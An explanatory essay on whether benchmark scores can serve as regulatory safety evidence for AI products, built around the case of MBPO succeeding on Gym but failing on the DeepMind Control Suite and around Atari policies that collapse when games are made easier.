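# Can success on one benchmark count as regulatory safety evidence for an AI product?

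## Benchmark scores and the questions a safety regulator asks

Artificial intelligence researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules of use and a score. Benchmark scores are inexpensive, public and easy to compare, so they appeal to regulators, standards bodies, hospital purchasing offices and anyone else who has to judge whether an AI product is safe. A result from simulated robotics gives reason to doubt that success on one benchmark can count as evidence for that judgement. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) reports that a popular training method beats the simpler method it is based on in one set of tasks but often falls behind it in another, although the tasks are similar and both sets run on the same physics engine.

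The main legal frameworks do not name a benchmark that a product has to pass. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of automated safety tests for small language models, makes this point about the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and China's interim rules for generative AI. All three still increase demand for measurable evidence of safety. A company therefore tends to present a benchmark score to a regulator as one part of its argument, and the regulator has to decide how much weight to give the score.

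### Benchmarks and test simulators

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) define a benchmark as a software library or dataset with guidelines for its standard use and performance measures, chosen in advance, for ranking algorithms. The fixed rules make a benchmark useful because two laboratories can run the same tasks and compare results without any contact.

A simulator for one particular product serves a different purpose from a benchmark, even if both run on the same software. Voelcker and colleagues describe an engineer who needs a controller for a specific robot. She takes a simulator of that robot, measures how far the simulation departs from the physical machine, tunes the training in simulation, and then runs the finished controller on the robot. A researcher who trains a system on Atari games, by contrast, seldom cares about Atari. The games represent a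 wider class of problems that nobody has managed to specify exactly, and the researcher hopes that what works on the games will work on the rest.

The engineer's simulator comes with a claim about a real machine and a check of that claim, but a benchmark usually comes with neither, which is a large difference for a regulator.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. At each step the system receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The situation then changes, and the system receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right. A standard example is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its state is the positions and speeds of its parts, and its actions are the torques on its joints. In one common version, the reward combines a bonus for staying upright, a bonus for forward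 speed and a small penalty for using a lot of torque. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot falls over or time runs out.

The decision rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Training aims at a policy with a high expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\right]$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small case. In their maze the goal pays 1 and every other step pays 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a system that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps earns a return of about 0.86 to 0.84, and one that wanders for 200 steps earns about 0.13.

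A policy's return measures only what the designer included in the reward. If the reward includes no penalty for hitting a bystander, a policy that hits bystanders can still have an excellent return.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into a policy. Two runs of the same algorithm will normally produce different policies, because the neural network starts from random values and each system's actions lead it to different experience. The random starting value of a run is its seed. Patterson and colleagues compare the algorithm to a subspecies of rat in a maze-learning study and each trained system to one rat, and no biologist would judge a subspecies by a single animal. When the researchers ran 30 copies of one simple algorithm in one simple maze, the best and the worst differed widely. Because of this variation, reinforcement learning (RL) researchers report averages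 over several seeds.

### Algorithm, policy and product

A benchmark score can describe a learning algorithm (how good the policies it produces tend to be), one trained policy, or a product. The product is the policy together with its hardware, software, safeguards, instructions and users, as a company puts it on the market. Similarly, a driving school has a pass rate, a pupil has a test result, and a taxi firm puts a driver on the road in a particular car, on a particular shift, with passengers. The school's pass rate is weak evidence of whether a particular pupil can drive, and a taxi with worn brakes is unsafe even with a good driver.

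RL benchmarks mostly score the algorithm rather than the individual policies it produces. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure, which is to train each algorithm for a fixed number of episodes, estimate the return of the resulting policy, and average over many training runs. In the paper's survey of RL papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, 91% of the empirical papers evaluated performance in this general way. Language-model benchmarks come closer to testing a policy because they usually test one trained model, but that model is only part of the chat service or medical assistant that people use.

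Regulators usually approve the product, and although schemes differ between sectors and countries, the pattern is fairly constant. The manufacturer states an intended use: what the product does, for whom and where. Someone then decides how much risk is acceptable for that use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that functional safety engineering expresses this as a target probability of dangerous failure. The manufacturer or an outside body tests the product before sale, often by following a technical standard. In the EU, following a standard can create a legal presumption that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. After the sale, the manufacturer watches for failures, and the authority can demand changes or take the product off the market. The AI Act follows this pattern for the systems it classes as high-risk.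 Most research, testing and development before a system goes on the market falls outside the Act, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act therefore doesn't cover a paper that reports a benchmark win, but it may well cover a product built with the same method.

The learning algorithm still matters to a regulator when training continues after approval. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose series on the subject had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, describes a retailer that screens job applicants with an AI system and periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. Each retraining may slightly shift the system's accuracy between demographic groups, and it produces a model that nobody tested before approval. Under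 *Recital 128* on the European Commission's AI Act pages, a change that may affect compliance turns a high-risk system into a new one that needs a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider fixed them in advance and the original assessment covered them. In effect, the authority then approves models that do not exist yet. It should therefore ask for evidence, gathered on the product's own task, of how much the models produced by the algorithm vary from run to run and from one year's data to the next.

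Even that may not be enough. In another hypothetical example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to set the ward's alarm thresholds based on those ratings. The maker of the rating system recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system now receives ratings outside the range for which its own maker validated it, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

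### From a score to a claim of safety

If a company submits a high benchmark score as evidence that its product is safe, four conditions must hold for the score to support that conclusion.

1. The score is correct.
2. It holds on similar tests.
3. It holds under the operating conditions: the people, places and situations in which customers are meant to use the product.
4. Good performance there means an acceptable rate of harm.

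A woman applies to drive a school minibus and offers her driving-test result as proof that the children will be safe. Her argument fails at step 1 if the examiner added up the faults wrongly. It fails at step 2 if she passed because she had practised that one route, and would have failed on a route across town. It fails at step 3 if she would pass on any route on a dry weekday morning with a silent examiner beside her, but drives badly on a dark, wet afternoon with fourteen children in the back. It can fail at step 4 even if she drives on that wet afternoon just as an examiner would like, because the mark sheet covers mirrors, signals and speed, and a driver with high marks on all three may still have more collisions than a school can accept.

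A regulator who is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

Step 3 doesn't strictly depend on step 2, because a result could fail on every similar test and still hold in use. An engineer with a well-checked simulator of her own robot can go straight from step 1 to step 3. A benchmark has no such direct link to the product, so similar tests are the easiest way to find out whether a score reflects a general ability or a quirk of one test. If the result fails on them, there is much less reason to believe step 3.

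*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, from external validity, the degree to which its results generalise to other people and settings. Other papers treat construct validity as one part of external validity, including *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), an early critique of general-purpose benchmarks, and *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper on tests that regulators might rely on. Keeping the two apart seems more useful for a regulator because the remedies differ. A test of the wrong property needs replacing, whereas a test of the right property in too few settings may only need repeating elsewhere. External validity is chiefly a matter of step 3. Weak construct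 validity can show up at step 2, when tests of supposedly the same thing disagree, and at step 4, when the thing measured turns out not to be safety.

Step 1, getting a correct score, takes more than correct addition, because a learning algorithm must also be run with enough random seeds. To find out how many, Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on fourteen environments, about 334,000 times for each pairing, and treated the outcome as the truth. They then drew small samples from it and counted how often the usual 95% confidence intervals missed. They concluded that the intervals need at least 100 seeds per pairing to be trustworthy. Highly cited papers have used one, three or five. The exact number will depend on the algorithms and tasks, but the gap is wide. Language-model research has a similar weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks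 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A score without an error bar may still be correct, but the regulator can't tell whether a difference between scores is real or due to luck. Even a steady score doesn't settle much beyond step 1. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that a benchmark can reproduce the same number while missing much of the property it is supposed to measure.

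Voelcker and colleagues set a requirement for benchmarks that an algorithm doing well on one should also do well on others with similar objectives. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, as they claim to, their scores should broadly rise and fall together (convergent validity) and should track each other more closely than they track tests of something else (discriminant validity). Bean and colleagues show how a single test can mislead. The AIME is a mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle, and a good result on it does not predict how a model will cope with larger ones. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two benchmarks may agree because they share a flaw.

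Paskov and colleagues cite Meta's test of whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content. The test did not account for users removing the model's safeguards, which they can do cheaply with further training. The result may have been accurate for the model as Meta tested it but a poor guide to its behaviour after others had modified it. Benchmarks rarely provide much evidence about whether their results hold in actual use. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. An artificial task can still predict behaviour in use, but someone needs to check whether it does.

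Safety engineers treat risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood, and most safety benchmarks report neither. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the scale. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats a warning that severe biases and safety problems can persist while a model's general capability improves, so a rising capability score can't substitute for a measure of risk.

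Yu and colleagues also show how far a pass rate can be from a risk. They take the share of harmful requests that a model, Claude 3 Haiku, fails to refuse and multiply it by how often such requests occur in a collection of real conversations:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

The model refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate or toxicity (95.1%). But self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real queries and hateful or toxic ones about 14 in 10,000, so the estimated rates of unrefused requests are roughly 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries. (The published figures for violence and sexual content do not multiply out as printed. The two prevalences seem to have been swapped, but either way the results are between about 1 and 12 per 1,000.) The calculation assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the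 test prompts, and it does not measure how many of the answers hurt anyone, or how badly. Whether 7 in 100,000 is acceptable depends on the intended use and on what a bad answer can lead to, and someone responsible for that use has to set the limit.

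## One learning algorithm tested on two similar benchmarks

Researchers can test step 2, whether a score holds on similar tests, by training the same learning algorithm on two benchmarks with closely related tasks. One well-studied case is Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), an algorithm from 2019 with about a thousand citations by late 2024. MBPO does very well on the simulated robots of OpenAI Gym. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine, it fails completely on six or seven of the fifteen tasks in the main study. Two small design choices in the algorithm cause much of the failure.

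### How MBPO learns

MBPO extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for robot control. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC in detail. SAC trains two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return after the robot takes a given action in a given state. Each time the robot acts, SAC stores one transition (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer. It then updates the networks using a random batch of stored transitions. The update moves the critic's estimate for each state and action closer to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and it shifts the actor towards actions with high critic estimates.

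SAC also gives credit for randomness. Its objective adds a bonus to the reward at every step:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1}+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the choice of action is, and $\alpha$ sets how much that randomness counts. A policy that still varies its actions keeps finding better ones. But the actor learns about rewards only through the critic, so if the critic's estimates are badly wrong, the policy will be bad too.

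SAC is a model-free method, meaning it doesn't predict what the simulator will do next. Such methods can need millions of steps of experience even for fairly simple tasks, according to Haarnoja and colleagues. MBPO is designed to avoid most of those steps by learning a model of the environment and training on the model's predictions. Researchers call algorithms of this kind Dyna-style, after the 1991 architecture that the idea goes back to. Below, "real" experience comes from the simulator, not a physical robot, and "synthetic" experience comes from the learned model.

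With the settings that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used, MBPO works as follows.

1. The policy takes one action in the simulator, and MBPO stores the real transition.
2. Every 250 steps, MBPO retrains its model on the stored transitions. The model consists of seven neural networks. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the reward, along with a variance that expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
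3. For every real step, MBPO generates 400 synthetic transitions. Each one starts from a real state in the buffer. The current policy picks an action, and the model supplies the next state and the reward. The synthetic experience goes one step ahead and stops.
4. MBPO makes 20 SAC updates for every real step, on batches of 256 transitions. Synthetic transitions make up 95% of each batch, so a batch holds about 243 synthetic transitions and 13 real ones.

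That proportion is high but not unusual. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, gives the usual range as 5 to 20 synthetic transitions for each real one, and explains that the real ones limit the damage from a faulty model.

The third stage predicts only one step ahead as a precaution, because errors build up when a model predicts from its own predictions. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested different prediction lengths on Gym's Hopper in *When to Trust Your Model*, the paper that introduced MBPO. One-step predictions kept much of the benefit of their best schedule, which increased the length from 1 step to 15. 200-step predictions did worse, and 500-step predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

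Janner and colleagues also tried to prove that using the model was safe, in the sense that improvement under the model would mean improvement in the real environment. They derived a guarantee of the form

$$\eta[\pi]\ \ge\ \hat{\eta}[\pi]-C$$

where $\eta[\pi]$ is the policy's true return, $\hat{\eta}[\pi]$ is its return according to the model, and the penalty $C$ grows with the model's error and with how far the policy has moved since it collected the data. A version of the bound for short predictions turned out to be too pessimistic to help. Taken literally, it recommends predicting zero steps ahead, which means not using the model at all. So the researchers measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy changed, found that it grew more slowly when the model had more data, and used the measurement to justify short predictions. The case for MBPO therefore rested on experiments from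 the start.

MBPO did very well in those experiments. On Gym's Ant, a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues also ran SAC on Hopper with as many updates per step as MBPO but without synthetic data. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual, so the gain came from the model.

### How the two suites differ

Both suites use MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move and touch the ground. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) introduced the newer suite in *DeepMind Control Suite* and described it as having an equivalent of every continuous-control robot in Gym except the Ant. They changed the scoring so that every learning curve would have the same scale, from 0 to 1,000. Nearly every task in the Control Suite runs for 1,000 steps and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The table compares the two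 versions of the Hopper, using details from Tassa and colleagues, Voelcker and colleagues, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil.

| | Gym Hopper | Control Suite Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Three powered joints | An extra link in the torso and four powered joints |
| Reward per step | Bonuses for staying upright and for speed, minus a torque penalty, on no common scale | Between 0 and 1, for torso height and (in the hop task) forward speed |
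| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues to 1,000 steps |
| Joints | More damping, more rotational inertia from the motors | Less of both |
| Numerical method | Smaller time steps, fourth-order Runge–Kutta | MuJoCo's default, semi-implicit Euler |

The two benchmarks handle falls differently, which affects the data the algorithm learns from. In Gym, a Hopper that falls is reset immediately, so most of the experience stored in the buffer shows it roughly upright. In the Control Suite, it stays on the ground and receives no reward, so an unskilled policy may fill the buffer with zero-reward transitions.

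The differences vary by robot. Gym's humanoid is stiffer and more heavily damped than its counterpart, whose designers wanted smoother, more natural movement. The two-legged walker has the same damping and motor inertia in both suites.

### The same settings on both suites

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained MBPO and SAC on six Gym tasks and fifteen Control tasks, with six seeds for each. They used the same settings for both suites. They also wrote their own, faster version of MBPO and checked that it reproduced the original results on Gym.

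On Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six tasks. On the Control Suite the researchers counted six tasks in which MBPO's policy never got better than the random policy it started with, while SAC learned them without trouble. In their follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, put the number at seven: three humanoid tasks, two tasks for a four-legged robot, and two for the Hopper. On the remaining Control tasks MBPO either learned more slowly than SAC or kept pace with it. (The first paper's conclusion, that synthetic data made learning less efficient on all fifteen tasks, is stronger than this.)

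MBPO without its synthetic data is SAC, so if everything else stays the same, the synthetic data must be responsible for the difference in results. The paper's settings table lists 20 updates per step for both algorithms, but according to a later passage SAC makes only one. If so, the number of updates could also have contributed to the difference. This is less worrying because, in a further experiment on two of the failing tasks, returns fell as the share of synthetic data in the batches rose. On the task in which a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share greatly reduced returns.

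They then repeated the comparison with a second algorithm, Aligned Latent Models (ALM). *Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022) describes how ALM compresses each observation into a short code, predicts the next code instead of the next full state, and trains the compression, the model and the policy towards a single objective. ALM also differs from the first algorithm in its base algorithm and how it explores. It too had done well on Gym. On six of the Control tasks, ALM performed strongly without synthetic data but made no progress with it.

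Those results all come from one team using one code base, but Voelcker and colleagues had already found the same thing on the Hopper with other code, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. They trained SAC, MBPO and ALM with 30 seeds each on the Gym Hopper, the Control Hopper, and a Gym Hopper whose episodes no longer end after a fall. On the standard Gym version, all three learned to hop, and the two model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, did as well as SAC or better. On the Control version, SAC did poorly and the other two received no reward, so someone choosing an algorithm from the Gym results would have picked one that failed completely on the Control Hopper.

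Early termination was the most obvious explanation for the gap, so the third version removed it from Gym. If that explanation were right, all the algorithms should have dropped to their Control Suite results. MBPO did get worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before. Termination therefore seems to matter for MBPO on this robot, but it can't explain why ALM fails on the Control Hopper.

Voelcker and colleagues also tried DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward and tries to learn clearly distinguishable behaviours. Its inventors had shown that it learned various kinds of hopping and other movement on the Gym Hopper. On the Control version, the Hopper mostly moved into a pose and held it. This met the algorithm's objective, because poses are easy to tell apart. On Gym, the rule that a fall ends the episode had apparently pushed the algorithm towards movement, but readers could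 not have known this from the original results.

### What it costs to be sure

Jordan and colleagues consider 100 seeds per algorithm and task the minimum for trustworthy confidence intervals. By that standard, six seeds, or even thirty, are too few. This hardly matters for the complete failures, because a policy that moves at random throughout training is easy to tell apart from one that walks. More seeds would matter for the tasks on which MBPO did slightly worse than SAC or matched it.

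Few laboratories have enough computing power to produce reliable confidence intervals. Jordan and colleagues estimate that papers using only a few random seeds would need at least 20 to 50 times more computing to do so. Even with 100 seeds, the intervals in their experiment were about 0.15 to 0.18 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Identifying the best of several algorithms could take 1,000 seeds or more if the algorithms performed similarly and the tasks were weighted so that no algorithm had an unfair advantage.

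Barkley and Fridovich-Keil calculate that training MBPO on six Control Suite tasks, with six seeds each, would have taken about 104 days on one graphics processor with the original code. Their own version took four days. At 100 seeds, the same experiment would take nearly five years with the old code and a little over two months with the new. These figures don't include training any other algorithm for comparison. The long training time probably helps explain why the failure went unnoticed for so long. Among all the papers that cite MBPO, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two that reported testing it on the Control Suite, and only Voelcker and colleagues had noticed a gap, on a single task.

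A regulator that asks for more seeds on more benchmarks may be asking for something only the largest companies can afford. Jordan and colleagues recommend spending some of the money on what they call scientific testing, which means experiments designed to find out how an algorithm works and when it will fail, rather than which algorithm does best. These experiments can be much smaller than benchmarks. About 35% of the empirical papers in their survey included one.

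### Repairs that failed

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used much of their first paper to look for a repair. They began with the quality of the learned model, which they measured as the size of its error relative to the size of the correct answer:

$$\frac{\|\hat{y}-y\|_2}{\|y\|_2}\times 100$$

Here $y$ is the true next observation and reward, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. The error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. On the failing Control tasks it settled above 25%, and for the Hopper it exceeded 100%. Always predicting zero would give an error of exactly 100%, so the Hopper model was less accurate than that by this measure, yet it supplied 95% of the training data.

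Better tuning did not help. The researchers tried 174 combinations of model settings in 441 training runs on two of the failing tasks. One run on the Hopper's standing task briefly reached a return of 93, then collapsed. SAC averages about 300 at the same stage.

Next they gave MBPO a perfect model by altering the simulator so that it could start from any stored state and using it to generate the "synthetic" transitions. MBPO started to learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, which it beats on Gym. This suggests that prediction errors were not the whole problem.

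Another possible cause was the critic. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the true discounted return must lie between 0 and 100 (leaving aside SAC's bonus for randomness), but in some failing runs the critic's estimates were around minus 100 million. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and so keeps its outputs from growing without limit. The critic's estimates became less extreme, but MBPO still could not consistently beat SAC.

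Finally, they tried resets. A network that has trained for a long time can lose some of its ability to learn, and 20 updates per step make this worse. Resetting the learned model every 20,000 steps changed nothing. Resetting the actor and the critic at the same interval helped MBPO a lot on the four-legged robot, where it overtook SAC without resets, and slightly on the walking humanoid. But SAC with resets was again well ahead of MBPO on most tasks.

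The researchers asked whether the gap was fundamental or whether modern techniques could fix it, and they concluded that it was fundamental.

### Two causes and a repair that mostly works

Ten months later, the same two researchers reported a fix for most of the problem. They compared Gym's walker task, on which MBPO succeeds, with the Control Suite's standing humanoid task, on which it fails. They trained SAC on each task, saved its experience, and gradually fed that experience to MBPO's model. The model now had good data, so any remaining problem had to come from the way it learned.

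On the humanoid task, the model predicted rewards close to zero, although the data contained rewards well above zero. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced this to the model's training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. MBPO trains each network to predict both the next state and the reward with a single loss. If the numbers that describe the state are much larger than the reward, errors in predicting the state make up most of the loss.

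Suppose, in an invented example, that the loss is the sum of the squared errors. One number in the state should change by 10, but the model predicts 8. The reward should be 0.1, but the model predicts 0.

$$(10-8)^2+(0.1-0)^2=4+0.01=4.01$$

The model has missed the reward entirely, yet this accounts for only 0.25% of the loss. Cutting the state error by 1%, from 2 to 1.98, lowers the loss by about 0.08, which is eight times as much as getting the reward exactly right. Now divide each error by the typical spread of the quantity in the data, say 10 for the state and 0.1 for the reward:

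$$\left(\frac{2}{10}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.1}{0.1}\right)^2=0.04+1=1.04$$

The reward error is now 96% of the loss, and training will work on it.

MBPO's actual loss divides each squared error by a variance that the network predicts for that output, which should offset some of the difference in scale. But the scale still mattered in experiments. When the researchers rescaled the targets as just described, the reward predictions became accurate, the critic's estimates recovered, and MBPO improved on the humanoid task for the first time.

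Near-zero reward predictions do so much damage because most of each batch is synthetic. If 5% of the transitions are real, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest are synthetic, with a reward of 0, the batch average is 0.03. The critic learns to assign a low value to every action, so the actor has no useful signal for improving, and the robot never collects the better experience that might correct the model. The Control Suite's designers had chosen rewards between 0 and 1 to make learning curves easier to read. On Gym, whose rewards have no such limit, the same flaw had done no visible harm.

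The second cause is residual prediction. MBPO's model predicts the change from the current state rather than the next state itself. If a knee angle goes from 0.50 to 0.52, the model has to produce 0.02. This common practice is usually sensible, since most quantities change little from one step to the next. On the humanoid task, however, the networks gave their predictions very high variances, which dropped sharply when the researchers had the model predict the next state directly. The drop may be partly due to units, because the next state varies more than the change does, so the same physical error looks smaller after rescaling. The returns are better evidence. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested all four combinations of rescaling and direct prediction on the seven failing tasks. With neither, or with direct prediction alone, MBPO stayed near the random level. Rescaling alone brought modest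 gains, and the two together produced strong and stable learning on five of the seven tasks.

On those five tasks, which are all the humanoid and four-legged ones, the repaired MBPO also beats SAC, and it still does as well as the original on Gym. This seems somewhat inconsistent with the earlier test, in which MBPO did not reliably come out ahead even with a perfect model. The two experiments covered different sets of tasks, which may partly explain this.

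The repaired MBPO still fails on the two Hopper tasks. The Control Hopper has a contact sensor whose reading changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground, and MBPO's model predicts such changes poorly because it outputs a smooth bell curve around a single value. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on the standing task but not on the hopping task, so at least one cause of the failure remains unknown.

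The flaw also affected later algorithms, many of which keep MBPO's learned model and change only how they use its output. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested M2AC and MACURA, two algorithms designed to guard against bad synthetic data. M2AC discards the half of the synthetic transitions on which its networks disagree most, and lowers the rewards of the rest according to how uncertain they are. MACURA can reject all the synthetic transitions. Both algorithms failed on the standing humanoid, and both recovered with the repair. Their safeguards rely on the model's own uncertainty, which did not reveal that the model was wrong about the rewards. The researchers tested one-step versions of both algorithms and did not tune either exhaustively, so the result is limited to one task and one set-up.

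### How far the result reaches

Any expert could list differences between the two suites, but it would have been hard to tell in advance which ones mattered. Given those differences, perhaps nobody should have expected the same results on both. Voelcker and colleagues concede that even the observations and actions differ between the two Hoppers, but they argue that an algorithm meant for legged robots in general should not depend on such details this much. Early termination looked like the most likely cause, but it explains only part of the Hopper result. The reward range had been public since 2018 and seems harmless in itself. It caused problems only in combination with a loss that nobody had rescaled, and researchers found the connection by examining the algorithm piece by piece. A list of the differences between a benchmark and a product's operating conditions is therefore useful mainly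 as a list of things to test.

These results don't count against model-based learning as a whole. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that DreamerV3, which also trains its policy on synthetic experience, is among the best algorithms on the Control Suite, and Voelcker and colleagues say the same of TD-MPC2 on the Control Hopper. Success on the Control Suite doesn't guarantee success on Gym either. In their follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite MR.Q, a recent algorithm that is the strongest overall across several control benchmarks but does worse on Gym than an older one. The title of their first paper alludes to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no optimisation method is best on every problem, but nobody could have predicted from the theorem alone that MBPO would fail on a humanoid.

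These studies can't tell us how often success on one benchmark fails to carry over to another. Voelcker and colleagues chose four algorithms whose inventors had all published results on the Gym Hopper. Inventors adjust an algorithm until it works on the benchmark they are using, so we should expect some loss elsewhere, and a random sample of algorithms might show a smaller loss. The studies do show that a large, repeatable advantage on one benchmark can vanish on a very similar one, for reasons that can't be seen from results on the first. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume step 2. At least for simulated robots, testing it means running the algorithm on the second benchmark.

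The studies also test learning algorithms, not finished policies. The researchers trained a new policy from scratch on each suite, and a policy trained to control the three joints of one Hopper could not run the other, which has four. Suppose the maker of a walking delivery robot tells a regulator that its training method beat the standard alternative on all six Gym tasks. The MBPO results are a good reason to give that claim very little weight. But if the maker has trained the policy and tested it thoroughly on the actual robot, the method's record on other benchmarks hardly matters, unless the maker plans to keep retraining the policy after approval.

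MBPO's failures on the Control Suite are also easy to see. If a robot can't stand up after hundreds of thousands of training steps, its maker will notice long before a regulator does, and the robot will not reach the market. None of these experiments measured harm or tested whether a policy that had passed its tests kept working in new conditions, which is closer to what happens when a company sells a product.

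## One trained policy tested under changed conditions

A company that sells a robot or a drug-dosing system usually trains the policy once and ships the same copy to every customer. Customers' homes, habits and bodies differ from the training conditions. This difference, called distribution shift, is the main threat to step 3, which goes from a good test result to a good result in use. Researchers can measure the effect of the shift by freezing a trained policy and testing it again under changed conditions. Two recent studies did this, one with Atari games and the other with simulated diabetes patients.

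### Atari games made easier

Atari 2600 games are the most widely used benchmark in RL, and the best policies outscore human experts on all of them. Researchers normally train and test a policy on the same version of a game. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced software that creates other versions. The games' source code isn't public, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it can paint every car black or stop the traffic by changing the memory cells that hold the cars' colours and movement.

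*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger version of the software to test policies on 17 games with about 30 changes. The policies had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and received no further training. Most of the changes make a game easier, and a policy that has learned the game properly should do at least as well on an easier version. Earlier researchers had tried harder versions, but a lower score on a harder game proves little, because people score lower on it too.

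Pong is the clearest case. Two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and each miss gives the other side a point. The first to 21 wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and a policy can play very well by following the paddle instead of the ball. In the changed version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the player hits it back. The player's task is still to hit the ball. A policy trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm, went from winning by 18 points in the original game to losing by 15 in the changed version.

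Importance maps, a popular way of inspecting policies, had not revealed this. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a policy's choice of action, and on Pong they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO on the changed version from the start, and the resulting policies won by 18 points. The algorithm can therefore learn to play without relying on the opponent, but the original game did not require it to.

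To compare losses across games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measure each score from the score of random play:

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the policy's score and $R$ is the score of random play, on the original game (old) and the changed one (new). Random play loses both versions of Pong by 20.6 points. The PPO policy scored 38.6 points more than random play on the original and 5.6 points more on the changed version, so it lost 85% of its lead over random play.

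The researchers also checked whether the changes made the games easier for people. They recruited 128 people online (the paper elsewhere gives totals of 134 and 160) and assigned each person one of 15 games. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for another 15. Scores rose in 13 games. They fell in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze, and slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player but also raised the reward for a robbery. Everyone played the changed version last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

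The table gives scores on the original game and then on the changed one, for four training algorithms and for the human players.

| Game and change | PPO | i-DQN | M-DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
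| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
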